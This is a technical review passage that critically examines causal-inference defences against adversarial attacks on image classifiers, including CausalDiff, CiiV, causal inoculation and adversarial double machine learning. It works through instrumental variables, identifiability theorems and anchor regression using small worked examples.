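CausalDiff uses no do-operator, and its loss, its purification and its search for C and S would all work unchanged if the model were described as an information bottleneck with two hidden codes. The graph contributes the decision to predict the label from C alone and to keep C and S independent. That is not enough to make the classifier robust. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues read C directly from the trained encoder, without purification or the search through the diffusion model, accuracy was 92% on clean CIFAR-10 images and zero under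 AutoAttack.

Rasal and colleagues use diffusion models to recover an image's noise terms, change one cause and generate the counterfactual image, which supplies what the meta-reviewer found missing. They suggest that such mechanisms could inspire "causally-informed generative recognition models". These models would have to compare labels using counterfactuals that neither deep CAMA nor CausalDiff computes.

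## Estimating causal effects when confounders are hidden

Style can help predict the label only if something links the two, and the collider in the CausalAdv graph does not link them. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) proposes that a hidden confounder U links them by affecting both the image X and the label Y. In its example, a network learns to recognise the digit 1 by counting vertical edges, because such edges usually accompany the digit. An attacker can then change the network's answer by altering a few edges, which is much easier than redrawing the digit.

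Tang and colleagues use a graph with the arrows U → X, U → Y and X → Y, where X is the image, Y is the label and U is the hidden confounder. A network trained on images and labels estimates P(Y|X), which mixes the effect of the image with the association that U creates. They want to estimate P(Y|do(X)), the distribution of the label if someone set the pixels without changing U. They argue that a valid perturbation leaves P(Y|do(X)) unchanged, so an attack must work entirely through the difference between P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)).

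They illustrate this with artificial images of triangles, squares and circles, scattered with small coloured blocks. Each block has an 80% chance of being blue in a triangle image, green in a square image and red in a circle image, so a classifier that looked at a single block would be right 80% of the time. PGD attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks and left the shapes alone. The experiment shows that a network will use a shortcut added to its data, but the attack was allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit.

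The graph needs some justification, because hidden confounding requires a label that depends on both the image and something outside it. A network computes its prediction from the pixels alone, so if Y is the prediction, as in their description of the graph, U can affect Y only through X, and P(Y|X) equals P(Y|do(X)). The same is true if Y is the label given by a human annotator who sees only the image. If content causes the label directly, as in CausalAdv, changing the pixels has no effect on Y, and P(Y|do(X)) is just P(Y), which is useless for classification. An annotator who sees both a photograph and the caption beside it on a web page would produce confounded labels, because the subject of the page influences both the photograph and the caption.

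### Regression and instruments in a linear model

If U were in the data, an analyst could remove its influence by averaging over it:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u).

This formula, the backdoor adjustment, needs P(y | x, u), which nobody can estimate without seeing U. A small linear model shows how much that matters. Let U, R and N be independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and let

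- X := R + U
- Y := X + 2U + N

Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, but the regression slope of Y on X is 2, because a large X tends to come with a large U, which also raises Y. Suppose the second equation were instead Y := 2X + N′, where N′ is independent noise with variance 3. X and Y would have the same joint distribution as before (variances 2 and 11, covariance 4), but the effect of X would be 2. No amount of data on X and Y can distinguish these models, so the causal effect is not identifiable from X and Y alone.

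Observing R settles the question. In the original model, raising R by 1 raises X by 1 and Y by 1, and dividing the second change by the first gives the correct effect, 1. In the alternative model Y rises by 2, and the ratio is 2, which is also correct. R is an instrument, and the general estimate is the covariance of R and Y divided by the covariance of R and X. It relies on three conditions:

- relevance: R changes X
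- independence: R shares no cause with Y, so it is unrelated to U
- exclusion: R affects Y only through X

The estimate fails quickly when either of the last two fails. In the table, V is another independent standard normal variable, and every row has the same true effect.

| Model | True effect of X on Y | Regression slope | Instrument's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
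| R also affects Y directly: Y := X + 2U + R + N | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| U also affects R: R := U + V | 1 | 1.8 | 1.67 |

If relevance is weak, the estimate is one tiny number divided by another, and sampling error makes it unreliable. Data on R and X can reveal weak relevance. The other two conditions involve the unseen U or a path that bypasses X, so an analyst usually has to justify them using knowledge of how R was generated.

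*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) describes a classic case from economics. Ability and family background affect both education and earnings, so comparing the earnings of more and less educated people gives a biased estimate of education's effect on earnings. David Card used living near a college as an instrument, since it makes education easier to obtain and has no obvious direct effect on earnings. This instrument is open to doubt, because families that value education may prefer to live near colleges.

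### Random masks as an instrument

Tang and colleagues' method, CiiV, uses an instrument modelled on the retina. Light receptors in the retina are densest at the centre, so a person sees an object differently depending on where they look. CiiV imitates this with a random mask R that keeps most pixels near a chosen centre and fewer further away. It uses nine centres per image. Before masking, it also shifts the brightness by a random amount three times and averages the results.

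They then assume that the causal part of the network's output grows in proportion to α, the share of the image that the mask leaves visible, and that the confounded part does not depend on the mask:

output on the masked image ≈ α · D + K,

where D is the causal effect of the whole image and K the effect of the confounder. For two masks i and j, the training loss adds a penalty

| αⱼ · outputᵢ − αᵢ · outputⱼ |.

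If D = 10 and K = 2, and the masks show 90% and 80% of the image, the outputs are 11 and 10 and the penalty is |0.8 × 11 − 0.9 × 10| = 0.2. If K were zero, the outputs would be 9 and 8, and the penalty would be zero. Minimising the penalty should therefore push K towards zero, even though U is unobserved. In practice CiiV applies the penalty to the network's internal features and adds it to the ordinary classification loss.

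The mask meets all three conditions. A random number generator chooses it without regard to the image, it changes the pixels, and it can influence the prediction only through them. However, CiiV does not use the mask as an instrument. In training, every masked copy of an image keeps the original's label, so R has no effect on the label, and the textbook estimate of the effect of X would be zero. Tang and colleagues replace the label with the network's own output. They also drop the textbook formula, partly because subtracting one output from another makes it hard for training to converge. They instead train the network so that its outputs for different views of an image agree after correcting for coverage.

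Whether this removes confounding depends on the assumption about α, which is not one of the three conditions. Tang and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that causal features are global structures, while adversarial patterns are local and collapse under masking. But a local pattern that one mask reveals and the other hides contributes K to one output and nothing to the other, which contradicts the formula. The penalty still discourages the network from using such a pattern, and does so more strongly. In the example, the penalty rises from 0.2 to 1.6 if only the first mask shows the pattern. It would discourage the use of a small causal detail, such as a bird's beak, in the same way. A confounder that fills the picture escapes the penalty. Tang and colleagues mention grass, which often appears with dogs, and the visible amount of grass grows with α just as the visible amount of dog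 does.

They accept part of this limitation. They write that their assumption covers only fragile patterns and leaves out meaningful confounders, such as the keyboard that usually accompanies a monitor, because an attacker limited to faint changes cannot draw or erase a keyboard. That defence doesn't work as well for grass, because an attacker can alter its texture slightly. They give such changes to grass as a way to disrupt a network's representation of a dog. The penalty also accounts for less than half of the method's benefit. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, training on masked images gave 18.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 23.1% with it, while ordinary training gave zero.

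### The attack's effect on features as an instrument

Kim and colleagues look for an instrument in the attack itself. They take a network that has gone through adversarial training and compare its internal features, at the last convolutional layer, for a natural image and for its attacked copy. The instrument R is the difference:

R = features of X̃ − features of X.

The treatment T is the attacked features, and the outcome is a set of "causal features" that would let the network predict the right label despite the attack. U stands for whatever produces misleading associations between attacked images and labels. The paper suggests that earlier explanations of adversarial examples, such as excessive linearity and non-robust features, are candidates for U.

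Dividing one covariance by another works only for linear relationships, so they use the generalised method of moments. Let k(X) be a proposed estimate of the effect of X. If it is correct and R is a valid instrument, the error Y − k(X) averages zero at every value of R. Multiplying the error by any function g(R) must then also give an average of zero, and a function g that gives anything else exposes a mistake in k. In the linear model above, the regression estimate k(X) = 2X leaves the error U + N − R. Multiplied by g(R) = −R, it averages 1. The correct estimate k(X) = X leaves 2U + N, which no function of R can exploit. Training can therefore be a game:

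min over k, max over g, of the average of (Y − k(X)) · g(R).

Both k and g are small neural networks in the adversarial version. Nobody can observe causal features, so Kim and colleagues judge the players by the label:

1. The test function g turns R into the most harmful change of features it can find, which they call a worst-case counterfactual. A penalty keeps its average close to that of R.
2. The estimator k receives g(R) and returns another change of features.
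3. The method adds each change to the natural features and passes the sums through the rest of the network, which gives two probabilities for the correct label.
4. The objective for the image is, up to its sign, the product of the two classification losses. The estimator tries to lower it and the test function to raise it.

With the sign as published, the formula would reward k for wrong answers. The results show the opposite, so the experiments presumably used the other sign. Under FGSM, PGD and a third attack, natural features plus k(R) gave the correct label more often than the attacked features did, and features altered by g gave it less often.

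This game differs from the textbook one, in which k must model the outcome from the confounded treatment and R is used only to check k's errors. Here k receives a version of the instrument instead of the treatment, and the labels train it to repair damage to the features. Its success shows that such repair is possible, but not that the repaired features cause the label, since k could also succeed by predicting the label from the attack.

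### Does the perturbation reveal the label?

For the instrument to be valid, R should not depend on the label or on its hidden causes. But an attack computes E from X, Y and the network's parameters θ. In Tang and colleagues' graph, U affects both X and Y and therefore also E. The label also affects E directly, so part of the association between the instrument and the outcome comes from the outcome's effect on the instrument. In the two-pixel example with the classifier (1, 8), the worst perturbation is −0.3y(1, 1), so y can be inferred from its sign.

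Kim and colleagues defend all three conditions. Relevance holds by construction, because the attacked features are the natural features plus R, and the measured correlation between R and the attacked features is between 0.7 and 0.9. A correlation that high is also a drawback, because an instrument identical to the treatment would reproduce the biased regression slope. The validity of the estimate therefore depends on the other two conditions.

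To support independence, they point out that adversarial training reduces a network's errors on attacked images, which they interpret as an effort to make the average error zero for any given R. As evidence, they report that their networks keep some robust accuracy, such as 44.8% on CIFAR-10 for VGG-16, a common image network. This is weak support, because that network still misclassifies more than half the attacked images, and those errors include ones the perturbation caused. Even low error would not make R independent of U, since independence depends on how R came about.

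They argue for excluding R because it means nothing without the natural features. When they passed R alone through the rest of the network, its accuracy was 0.0% for all three networks on all three datasets. But on CIFAR-10, a network that received no information would always give the same answer and be right on 10% of the test images. To be wrong every time, it needs an input that depends on the label. The test therefore suggests that R carries information about Y, at least about which class to avoid, although it does not show how much a network trained for the purpose could extract.

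The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues gives a better idea of how much useful signal adversarial perturbations carry. On a restricted version of ImageNet, with target classes chosen at random, the new network reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 96.6% after normal training. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeats the experiment with universal perturbations, which are not tailored to individual images, and finds that they still carry some useful signal, but less than image-specific perturbations do.

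This evidence is indirect. Ilyas and colleagues attacked ordinary networks towards a chosen class, whereas Kim and colleagues push adversarially trained networks away from the correct one. Some perturbations, such as Nakkiran's, also teach a new network almost nothing. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs. Still, whoever proposes an instrument has to justify it, and one computed from the label needs strong justification. A more convincing instrument would be a coin toss that decides whether to add a fixed perturbation chosen without looking at the image or its label.

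The estimator k also needs the natural features, which a deployed classifier does not have when it receives an attacked image, so Kim and colleagues use it only in training. They look for a small change to the natural image, within the usual pixel limit, that makes the network's prediction match the prediction from the causal features. The training loss then penalises the network if its prediction for the attacked image differs from its prediction for the changed image. They call this causal inoculation. It gives the network a softer target than the bare label, which might help even if R is not a valid instrument.

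### Adversarial double machine learning

The same group tried another estimator in the same year, in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023). They had observed that some classes remain much easier to attack than others, whatever the network or the defence. They wanted to measure the effect of a perturbation on the prediction and train the network to reduce it.

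Double machine learning estimates causal effects when the confounders are observed. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of a drug dose on blood pressure and has records of the patient characteristics that influence both. One model predicts the dose from those characteristics, and another predicts the blood pressure. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the observed value and regresses the blood pressure residuals on the dose residuals.

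In the linear model above, with U now visible, this method predicts X by U and Y by 3U. Subtracting these predictions leaves R and R + N, and regressing the second on the first gives the correct slope of 1. Small errors in the predictions barely change the slope, a property called Neyman orthogonality. For example, using 0.9U and 2.8U instead gives a slope of about 1.01. To keep overfitting from distorting the result, the researcher fits the two prediction models on one part of the data, computes the slope on another, and then swaps the parts. If U is hidden, the researcher cannot subtract its effects, and the slope is 2 again.

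In the adversarial version, the clean image X replaces the patient's characteristics, the perturbation E replaces the dose, and the label replaces the blood pressure. The network's output on X + E equals its output on X plus terms in E, E² and so on, and Lee and colleagues treat the coefficients of these terms as the causal parameter. The method requires the remaining error to average zero for any given X and E. They justify this requirement by noting that adversarial training aims to make predictions insensitive to perturbations, and should do so with unlimited data. In practice, they assume the requirement holds only for perturbations that PGD finds.

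A successful defence would achieve that, but a defender cannot assume it in advance. PGD computes E from the label, so where the image leaves the label in doubt, E can reveal it, and the error no longer averages zero given E. Lee and colleagues also keep only the perturbations that fool the network, which selects the treatment by its outcome.

A simpler objection is that measuring the effect of E on a network's output doesn't require an estimator for hidden or observed confounders. Anyone with the network can run it on X and on X + E and compare the results. Confounding is a problem when the researcher doesn't control who receives the treatment, but here the researcher adds the perturbation. The coefficients in question are derivatives of the network, which can be computed directly.

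The estimate multiplies the network's gradient by 1/p − 1 (and reverses its sign), where p should be the probability of the perturbation given the image. Since that probability is unknown, Lee and colleagues substitute the network's confidence in the wrong class. Computing and minimising the full estimate would be too expensive, so they turn it into a training loss:

1. Attack a batch of images with PGD and split the batch in half.
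2. Compute an ordinary adversarial training loss on one half.
3. In the other half, keep the images whose attack succeeded. Multiply the loss on each attacked image by 1/p − 1 and add the loss on its clean copy.
4. Update the network on the sum of the losses from both halves.

The weight is 4 if the network gives the wrong class a probability p of 0.2, 1 if p is 0.5, and about 0.11 if p is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on images that the attack only just pushed over the decision boundary, and gives little weight to those on which the network is confidently wrong. This may well be sensible, but the usual reason for dividing by p is different. It corrects for some treatments being more common than others.

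Lee and colleagues report that the method shrinks their causal parameter, as expected, since training was designed to reduce it. For a ResNet-18, the parameter was 67% of its value under ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet. But robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about six percentage points on both datasets, so the size of the reduction poorly predicts the gain in robustness.

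## Whether the hidden variables can be recovered from data

Deep CAMA, CausalDiff and CausalAdv all estimate hidden variables and name the estimates after nodes in a graph. Calling an estimate "content" is justified only if no other variable would fit the data equally well under the model's assumptions. This condition fails easily, as small examples show, and several theorems describe when it holds.

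### Rival models that fit the same data

A latent variable model of labelled images has a distribution for the hidden variables C and S, a function f that turns them into an image, and a rule that gives the label from C. Any one-to-one map T gives a second model, with hidden variables (C′, S′) = T(C, S) and an image function that undoes T before applying f. Both models produce exactly the same images. No data can exclude the second model if C′ and S′ also satisfy the first model's assumptions, such as independence, and the label depends on C′ alone.

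Latent variables are identifiable up to a class of maps if every alternative set of latent variables that produces the same data distribution is related to the true set by a map in that class. Let C and S be the true content and style variables, and C′ and S′ the recovered ones. A map that rescales C and S separately is harmless. A map that mixes content into S′ but leaves C′ a function of C alone is acceptable if the only goal is to predict the label from C′. If the map mixes style into C′, content has not been separated from style.

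Suppose there are no labels, and C and S are independent standard normal variables. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

C′ = (C − S)/√2, S′ = (C + S)/√2.

The new variables are again independent and standard normal, so the rival fits the images perfectly. But two images that both had content 1, with styles 1 and −1, now have contents 0 and 1.41. The same construction works for any independent variables with continuous distributions, because one can convert them into normal variables, rotate them, and convert them back. Locatello and colleagues published a general theorem of this kind in 2019. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) summarises it as showing that unsupervised learning cannot guarantee disentangled latent variables.

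Labels rule out that rotation, because the label would no longer depend on C′ alone, but they do not rule out every map that mixes C and S, as the following example shows. Let C and S be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y be the sign of C. The points (C, S) fill a square, with label +1 on the right half and −1 on the left. The map rotates points within 0.3 of the centre of each half, (0.5, 0) or (−0.5, 0), by 90 degrees about that centre. Between distances 0.3 and 0.4, the angle shrinks smoothly to zero, and all other points stay fixed.

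This twist preserves areas, so the points still fill the square evenly, and C′ and S′ are independent and uniform like the originals. No point crosses from one half to the other, so Y is still the sign of C′. Close to (0.5, 0), however,

C′ = 0.5 − S and S′ = C − 0.5.

In that region, the rival model's content depends only on the original model's style. For example, two images with content 0.5 and styles 0.2 and −0.2 in the original model have contents 0.3 and 0.7 in the rival. Both models give the same joint distribution of images and labels, so we cannot tell them apart by collecting a larger dataset or training a better network.

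CausalDiff's toy data have the same weakness. The label depends on a single weighted sum of the eight content numbers, so it carries no information about the other seven directions in which content can vary.

### Extra data that exclude the rivals

Knowing the conditions in which each picture was taken can help recover the hidden variables. Suppose C and S are independent both by day and by night. Each has variance 1 by day, and at night the variance of S rises to 4 while that of C stays at 1. After the 45-degree rotation, C′ and S′ are still independent by day. At night each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, so the rotated model violates the independence assumption and can be ruled out.

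Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) proved an identifiability result for nonlinear image functions, in a model called the identifiable VAE. The result requires the latent variables to be independent given an observed auxiliary variable, such as the time of day. This variable must also change their distributions in sufficiently different ways. If there are two latent variables, each normal with a mean and a variance that can both change, the auxiliary variable must take at least five values.

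The label cannot serve as the auxiliary variable in the CausalAdv graph because style is independent of it. The distribution of style is therefore the same for every label, and the diversity condition fails. The twisted square is an example of this failure, because C and S are independent given the label, and so are C′ and S′.

Pairs of images that share their content, such as a photograph and a recoloured or cropped copy, provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose a function h gives the same output for both images in every pair. If the second image can have any style, whatever its content, then h cannot depend on style. A constant function would also pass this test, so h must retain as much information as possible, which makes it a one-to-one function of C. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines in 2021 for smooth and invertible image functions. A pair with content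 0.5 and styles 0.2 and −0.2 would rule out the twisted rival, which assigns the two images different contents.

"Content" here means whatever the program keeps fixed. If the program flips letters from left to right, the difference between b and d becomes style, and h will discard it.

Interventions on the latent variables can also reveal them. Let an image have two pixels, X₁ = 2C and X₂ = C + S, where C and S are independent and have variance 1. The pixels have variances 4 and 2 and covariance 2, but a model with rotated latent variables gives the same values. If an intervention raises the variance of S to 4, the variance of X₂ rises to 5 while the variance of X₁ and the covariance stay the same, so the variable that changed must affect only the second pixel. A similar intervention on C would show that C affects the two pixels in the ratio 2 to 1.

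Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one hard intervention on each latent variable is generally enough to recover these variables when the image is a linear function of them and they are linear functions of one another. Theorems for nonlinear image functions require more, such as two different hard interventions on each latent variable. These theorems all assume that f stays the same while the distribution of the latent variables changes.

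### The theorem that CausalDiff cites

CausalDiff has neither pairs nor interventions, only labelled images from one source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that the identifiability of such models "can be guaranteed under mild conditions", and they cite Liu and colleagues. The cited theorem does cover a single source of labelled images. It also allows C and S to be dependent, as when desks usually appear in offices and beds in bedrooms. It assumes the following:

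- The image is f(C, S) plus independent noise, and f is one-to-one.
- The label probabilities are a one-to-one function g of C, so no two contents give the same probabilities.
- The logarithm of the joint density of C and S is bounded, as are its first two derivatives. This excludes a style that is an exact function of content.
- The noise is either vanishingly small or of a suitable type, such as normal noise with a known distribution.
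- The trained model reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels exactly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned content C′ depends only on the true content C. They accept that the learned style may still contain content.

With normal noise, one can mathematically undo the blurring it causes and obtain the distribution of noise-free images, along with the label probabilities for each. The true model gives a noise-free image the label probabilities g(C), and the learned model gives it g′(C′). Both models fit the data, so g′(C′) = g(C). Since g′ is one-to-one, C′ = g′⁻¹(g(C)), which does not involve S.

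For example, the label in the twisted square could instead be +1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4C. Among images to which the rival assigns content 0.3, the true content ranges from 0.28 to 0.72, so the probability of label +1 ranges from 0.61 to 0.79. The rival must give all these images the same probability, so it no longer fits the data, and the uncertain labels identify the content.

Labelled photographs rarely provide such uncertainty. If every picture of a cat is clearly a cat, then g has only as many values as there are classes. It can be one-to-one only if content has equally few values, in which case content is just the label. Even when labels are uncertain, the number of classes limits the dimension of content. CIFAR-10 has ten label probabilities that sum to 1, so only nine can vary freely, and no continuous one-to-one function maps more than nine dimensions into nine. The theorem therefore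 cannot identify a continuous content variable with more than nine dimensions on CIFAR-10. The toy data fail the one-to-one condition.

If g is not one-to-one, the proof still shows that g′(C′) = g(C), so the two models assign the same label probabilities to every noise-free image. An accurate classifier would provide those probabilities anyway.

CausalDiff also departs from the theorem in smaller ways. The theorem requires a prior whose log density has a lower bound, but CausalDiff uses a normal prior, which has none. Confining the latent variables to a large box would fix this. The theorem also requires the model to match the data exactly, which CausalDiff's information bottleneck works against, and it assumes unlimited data.

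CausalDiff's penalty on dependence between C and S cannot replace the missing condition. Liu and colleagues point out that statistical independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for identifying content. Redefining style can also make the two variables independent. In the Morpho-MNIST example, the slant depends on the digit, S := −27 + 6C + 3N_S, but the noise term N_S does not. Using N_S as the style gives two independent variables, C and N_S, that generate the same images. An upright four then has style 1 and an upright zero has style 9, because style now measures how unusual the slant is for that digit.

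Zhang, Chen and colleagues also plotted the latent vectors that CausalDiff inferred for 5,000 test images it had classified correctly. The content vectors formed clusters by class, with some overlap between dogs, cats and birds, while the style vectors showed no relation to class. The training objective rewards this pattern. The plot is weak evidence that C is the true content, because the twisted rival would pass the same test.

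Liu and colleagues' experiments show that a model of this kind can work in a case the theorem does not explain. They trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, shifting each 0 about five pixels in one direction and each 1 about five pixels in the other, with a standard deviation of one pixel. On centred digits, an ordinary network was right 42.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Their model was right 81.4% of the time, and 97.6% when it also learned from unlabelled test images.

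A rule based only on position would misclassify about three training images in ten million, so the training set almost certainly contained no image in which position and shape pointed to different labels. Zeros and ones are also easy to tell apart, which leaves g far from one-to-one. The model's preference for shape probably came from its architecture and the requirement to generate the image. The graph still seems to have helped, because a version that let the label depend on both latent variables did worse on every task tested.

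### CausalAdv's estimate of style

CausalAdv estimates content as the vector of label scores, Ĉ = W_c r, where r is the network's internal representation. It estimates style as the uncorrelated remainder, Ŝ = W_s r plus noise. Zhang, Gong and colleagues rely on the two estimates being independent, which is true if r is normally distributed.

Wrong estimates can also be independent of each other. Suppose r happens to consist of the true C and S, both standard normal, and the label scores use the weights (1, 0.5). Then

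Ĉ = C + 0.5S and Ŝ = S − 0.5C.

Ĉ and Ŝ are uncorrelated, and therefore independent, but a fifth of the variance of Ŝ comes from content and a fifth of the variance of Ĉ comes from style. This is the rotation problem again, with a smaller angle. The construction produces an independent pair for any classifier weights, so we can't use their independence to tell whether the weights have recovered the content.

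The assumption that r is normal is also doubtful, because a trained classifier tends to gather the images of each class into a cluster. Suppose three equally common classes lie at (Ĉ, Ŝ) = (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correlation between Ĉ and Ŝ is zero, yet Ŝ alone identifies the second class.

Even whether Ĉ and Ŝ are uncorrelated depends on the covariance of r, which changes during training and can differ between natural and attacked images. Suppose r has two uncorrelated components of variance 1, with Ĉ their sum and Ŝ their difference. If an attack raises the variance of the second component to 4, the correlation between Ĉ and Ŝ becomes −0.6. CausalAdv applies the same W_s to both kinds of image, so its estimates will generally be correlated for at least one of them. Reliably estimating the true S would require the kind of evidence that pairs or interventions supply.

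### Whether attacks can serve as interventions

The attacked images produced by adversarial training do not provide the interventional data that the theorems need. The theorems require the distribution of C or S to change while f stays fixed. CausalAdv describes each attack as a soft intervention, but the intervention is on E. In its graph, P(x, y) and the distributions of C and S are the same whatever the attack. Attacking more networks therefore gives more adversarial distributions without any variation in content or style.

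One could treat E as another latent variable, so that the image function is X̃ = f(C, S) + E. This function is not one-to-one, because E alone has as many dimensions as the image. Many combinations of C, S and E give the same attacked image.

The attack also lacks the independence that makes an intervention informative. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) defines an intervention as drawing the value of a chosen latent variable from a known distribution, regardless of its causes. An attack instead computes the perturbation E from the image X, the label Y and the network's parameters θ. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel was −0.1y after an attack on the classifier (1, 8) and 0.5y after an attack on (1, −1). Someone who treated these values as the results of interventions on a hidden cause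 would conclude that the cause follows the label exactly, in a direction that depends on the network.

A natural image and its attacked copy share their content, but pairing them recovers only coarse information about that content if h must ignore every allowed perturbation. If two natural images differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, some attacked image lies within ε of both, so h must give both the same output. It follows that h is constant along any chain of natural images in which each differs from the next by at most 2ε in every pixel. If content varies continuously, such chains can connect images with very different content. So h can retain at most which group of connected images a picture belongs to. That might be enough to recover the label if the classes are more than 2ε apart, but not a detailed content variable.

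The same overlap limits how accurately anyone can recover content from an attacked image. Suppose that raising C by 1 changes no pixel by more than 0.5. Two images with the same style whose contents differ by 0.12 then differ by at most 0.06 in any pixel, which is less than 2ε at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 8/255. An attacker can therefore turn both into the same image, so any estimate of C from that image will be wrong by at least 0.06 for one of them.

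Suitable interventions on the causes of images exist. Data such as Morpho-MNIST and the lighting photographs could help identify slant or lighting as latent variables, but they would not show which pixel patterns a particular network is sensitive to.

### What a wrong content variable costs

A defender using a rival model that fits the data exactly would lose no classification accuracy, provided that the defender could search the model perfectly. The twisted rival can generate the same noise-free images with the same labels, so an exact version of CausalDiff's search would find the same best image and report the same label, even under attack. But without identifiability, the defender cannot justify the claim that the variable is content, or any guarantee that depends on that claim.

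The loss matters in practice if the defender uses content for something other than predicting the original label. Suppose a new task is to decide whether C is above 0.5. In the inner part of the right-hand circle, the twisted rival has C′ = 0.5 − S, so its output depends on whether the style S is negative.

Recovery can also fail when the association between content and style changes. Sreekumar and Boddeti created points in a plane that form a windmill. A binary content variable chooses the blade, and a binary style variable, which normally copies the content, chooses the distance from the centre. They trained a network on 40,000 labelled points to compute separate features for the two variables. For 400 of these points, they set the style by a fair coin flip. The network recovered the content of 99.97% of ordinary points, but of only 58.56% of points with randomly set style. Always guessing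 the more common content would have been right about 60% of the time.

In this test the image function was one-to-one and the training data included labels for both variables, so the content was recoverable in principle. The network still relied on style, probably because the blades bend and the distance is easier to read. Giving the 400 points as much weight as the others raised accuracy on randomly set styles to 68.65% but lowered it on ordinary points to 93.24%. So even when a variable is identifiable, a network trained on finite data may not find it.

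Small errors in the recovered content can also add up. Suppose the label depends on whether the sum of n independent standard normal content variables is above zero, and an attacker can shift the defender's estimate of every variable by 0.1. The attacker can then shift the estimated sum by 0.1n, while the sum's standard deviation is √n. The attacker can flip the predicted label of about 8% of images when there is one content variable, 22% when there are eight and 58% when there are 64.

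In a toy study, CausalDiff measured the cosine distance between the latent vector that predicts the label before and after an attack. The average was 0.29 for the model with a single latent vector and 0.27 for the model that separated content from style, so separation made the recovered variable only slightly more stable, although the average change in the predicted probability fell from 0.32 to 0.22. In the full image model, AutoAttack could still shift the encoder's estimate of content far enough to make every prediction wrong.

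## What causal structure guarantees against an attacker

A defender who knew which variables cause the label could build a predictor on them. Statisticians have proved that such a predictor keeps its accuracy however strongly someone disturbs the other variables. Much of the hope for causal defences rests on this result, but the proofs cover tabular data rather than pixels.

### The worst-case theorem

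Let Y be a number to predict and X a list of measured variables, some of which directly cause Y:

Y := β·X + N_Y

The coefficient vector β is zero for every variable that does not directly cause Y. The noise N_Y has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the causes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers all environments, such as countries or experiments, that neither act directly on Y nor change its equation. The distribution of Y given its causes is the same in every such environment, because it depends only on the equation and the noise. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had noticed this by 1943.

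A worst-case result follows in a few lines. The predictor β·X misses Y by exactly N_Y, so its mean squared error is σ² in every environment. Any other coefficient vector b misses by (β − b)·X + N_Y. Now let an outsider set all the measured variables at once to X = t(β − b), for some number t. The mean squared error of b becomes

σ² + t²‖β − b‖⁴,

which grows without limit as t grows. So β has the smallest worst-case error over all these environments, and no other vector matches it. Bühlmann concludes that one can think of the causal coefficients as the solution to a worst-case prediction problem, a view he shares with Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*.

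Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version that does not mention causes. They assume that some subset of the variables predicts Y in the same way in every environment. Regression on that subset then minimises the largest squared error over all test distributions that preserve this relationship. They call the theorem "Adversarial" because the opponent may choose everything else about the test distribution, including how the remaining variables depend on Y. The assumption must also hold in the test environment, which training data cannot show. They believe that nobody can prove anything useful about unseen environments without an assumption of this type.

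The result still holds with a hidden confounder U. The true causal function has the same average error under every intervention on X. If at least one of the possible interventions cuts the link between U and X, no other function has a smaller average error under that intervention, so none can have a smaller worst-case average error. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) states this as a proposition.

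### Shifts of limited size

An attacker who must stay within ε cannot make arbitrarily strong interventions. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, asked what the best predictor is when the shifts are limited, and their example is easy to work through by hand. Let A be a coin toss worth +1 or −1, which the analyst records, and let U be a hidden confounder:

- X := A + U + N_X
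- Y := X + 2U + N_Y

U and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables. At test time, someone replaces A with a fixed shift v. A predictor bX then has mean squared error

(1 − b)²(v² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

| Coefficient b | No shift | Shift 1, as in training | Shift √5 | Shift 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the best without any shift | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 103 |
| 5/3, least squares | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 47.7 |
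| 9/7, the best if shifts may reach √5 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| 1, the causal effect | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient is perfectly stable, but it is the worst of the four when there is no shift. Least squares beats it for every shift smaller than 2. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) describes this as common when the test data contain only bounded perturbations.

Anchor regression finds the compromise without knowing the equations. It splits the prediction error into the part that A predicts and the part that it doesn't, then minimises

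(mean square of the unpredicted part) + k · (mean square of the predicted part).

In the example, the predicted part is (1 − b)A, so the sum equals the error formula above with v² = k. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this equality holds generally in linear models. The penalised error is the largest error that can result from shifting the variables in the directions A already moved them, at up to √k times the typical strength. With k = 1 the method is least squares. As k grows, b approaches the causal effect if A is a valid instrument.

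The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. If someone shifts U by t instead, the causal predictor's error is 5 + 4t² and the least-squares predictor's is about 3.7 + 1.8t², so the causal predictor is worse for every t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that using direct causal effects for prediction "does not protect against arbitrary perturbations".

Bühlmann contrasts these sets of shifts with the usual kind of robust optimisation, which protects against every distribution within some distance of the training data. The usual kind covers norm-bounded attacks, since they move each image by at most ε in any direction. Anchor regression protects against stronger versions of changes already present in the training data, but an attacker has no reason to choose those changes.

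### From measurements to attacked images

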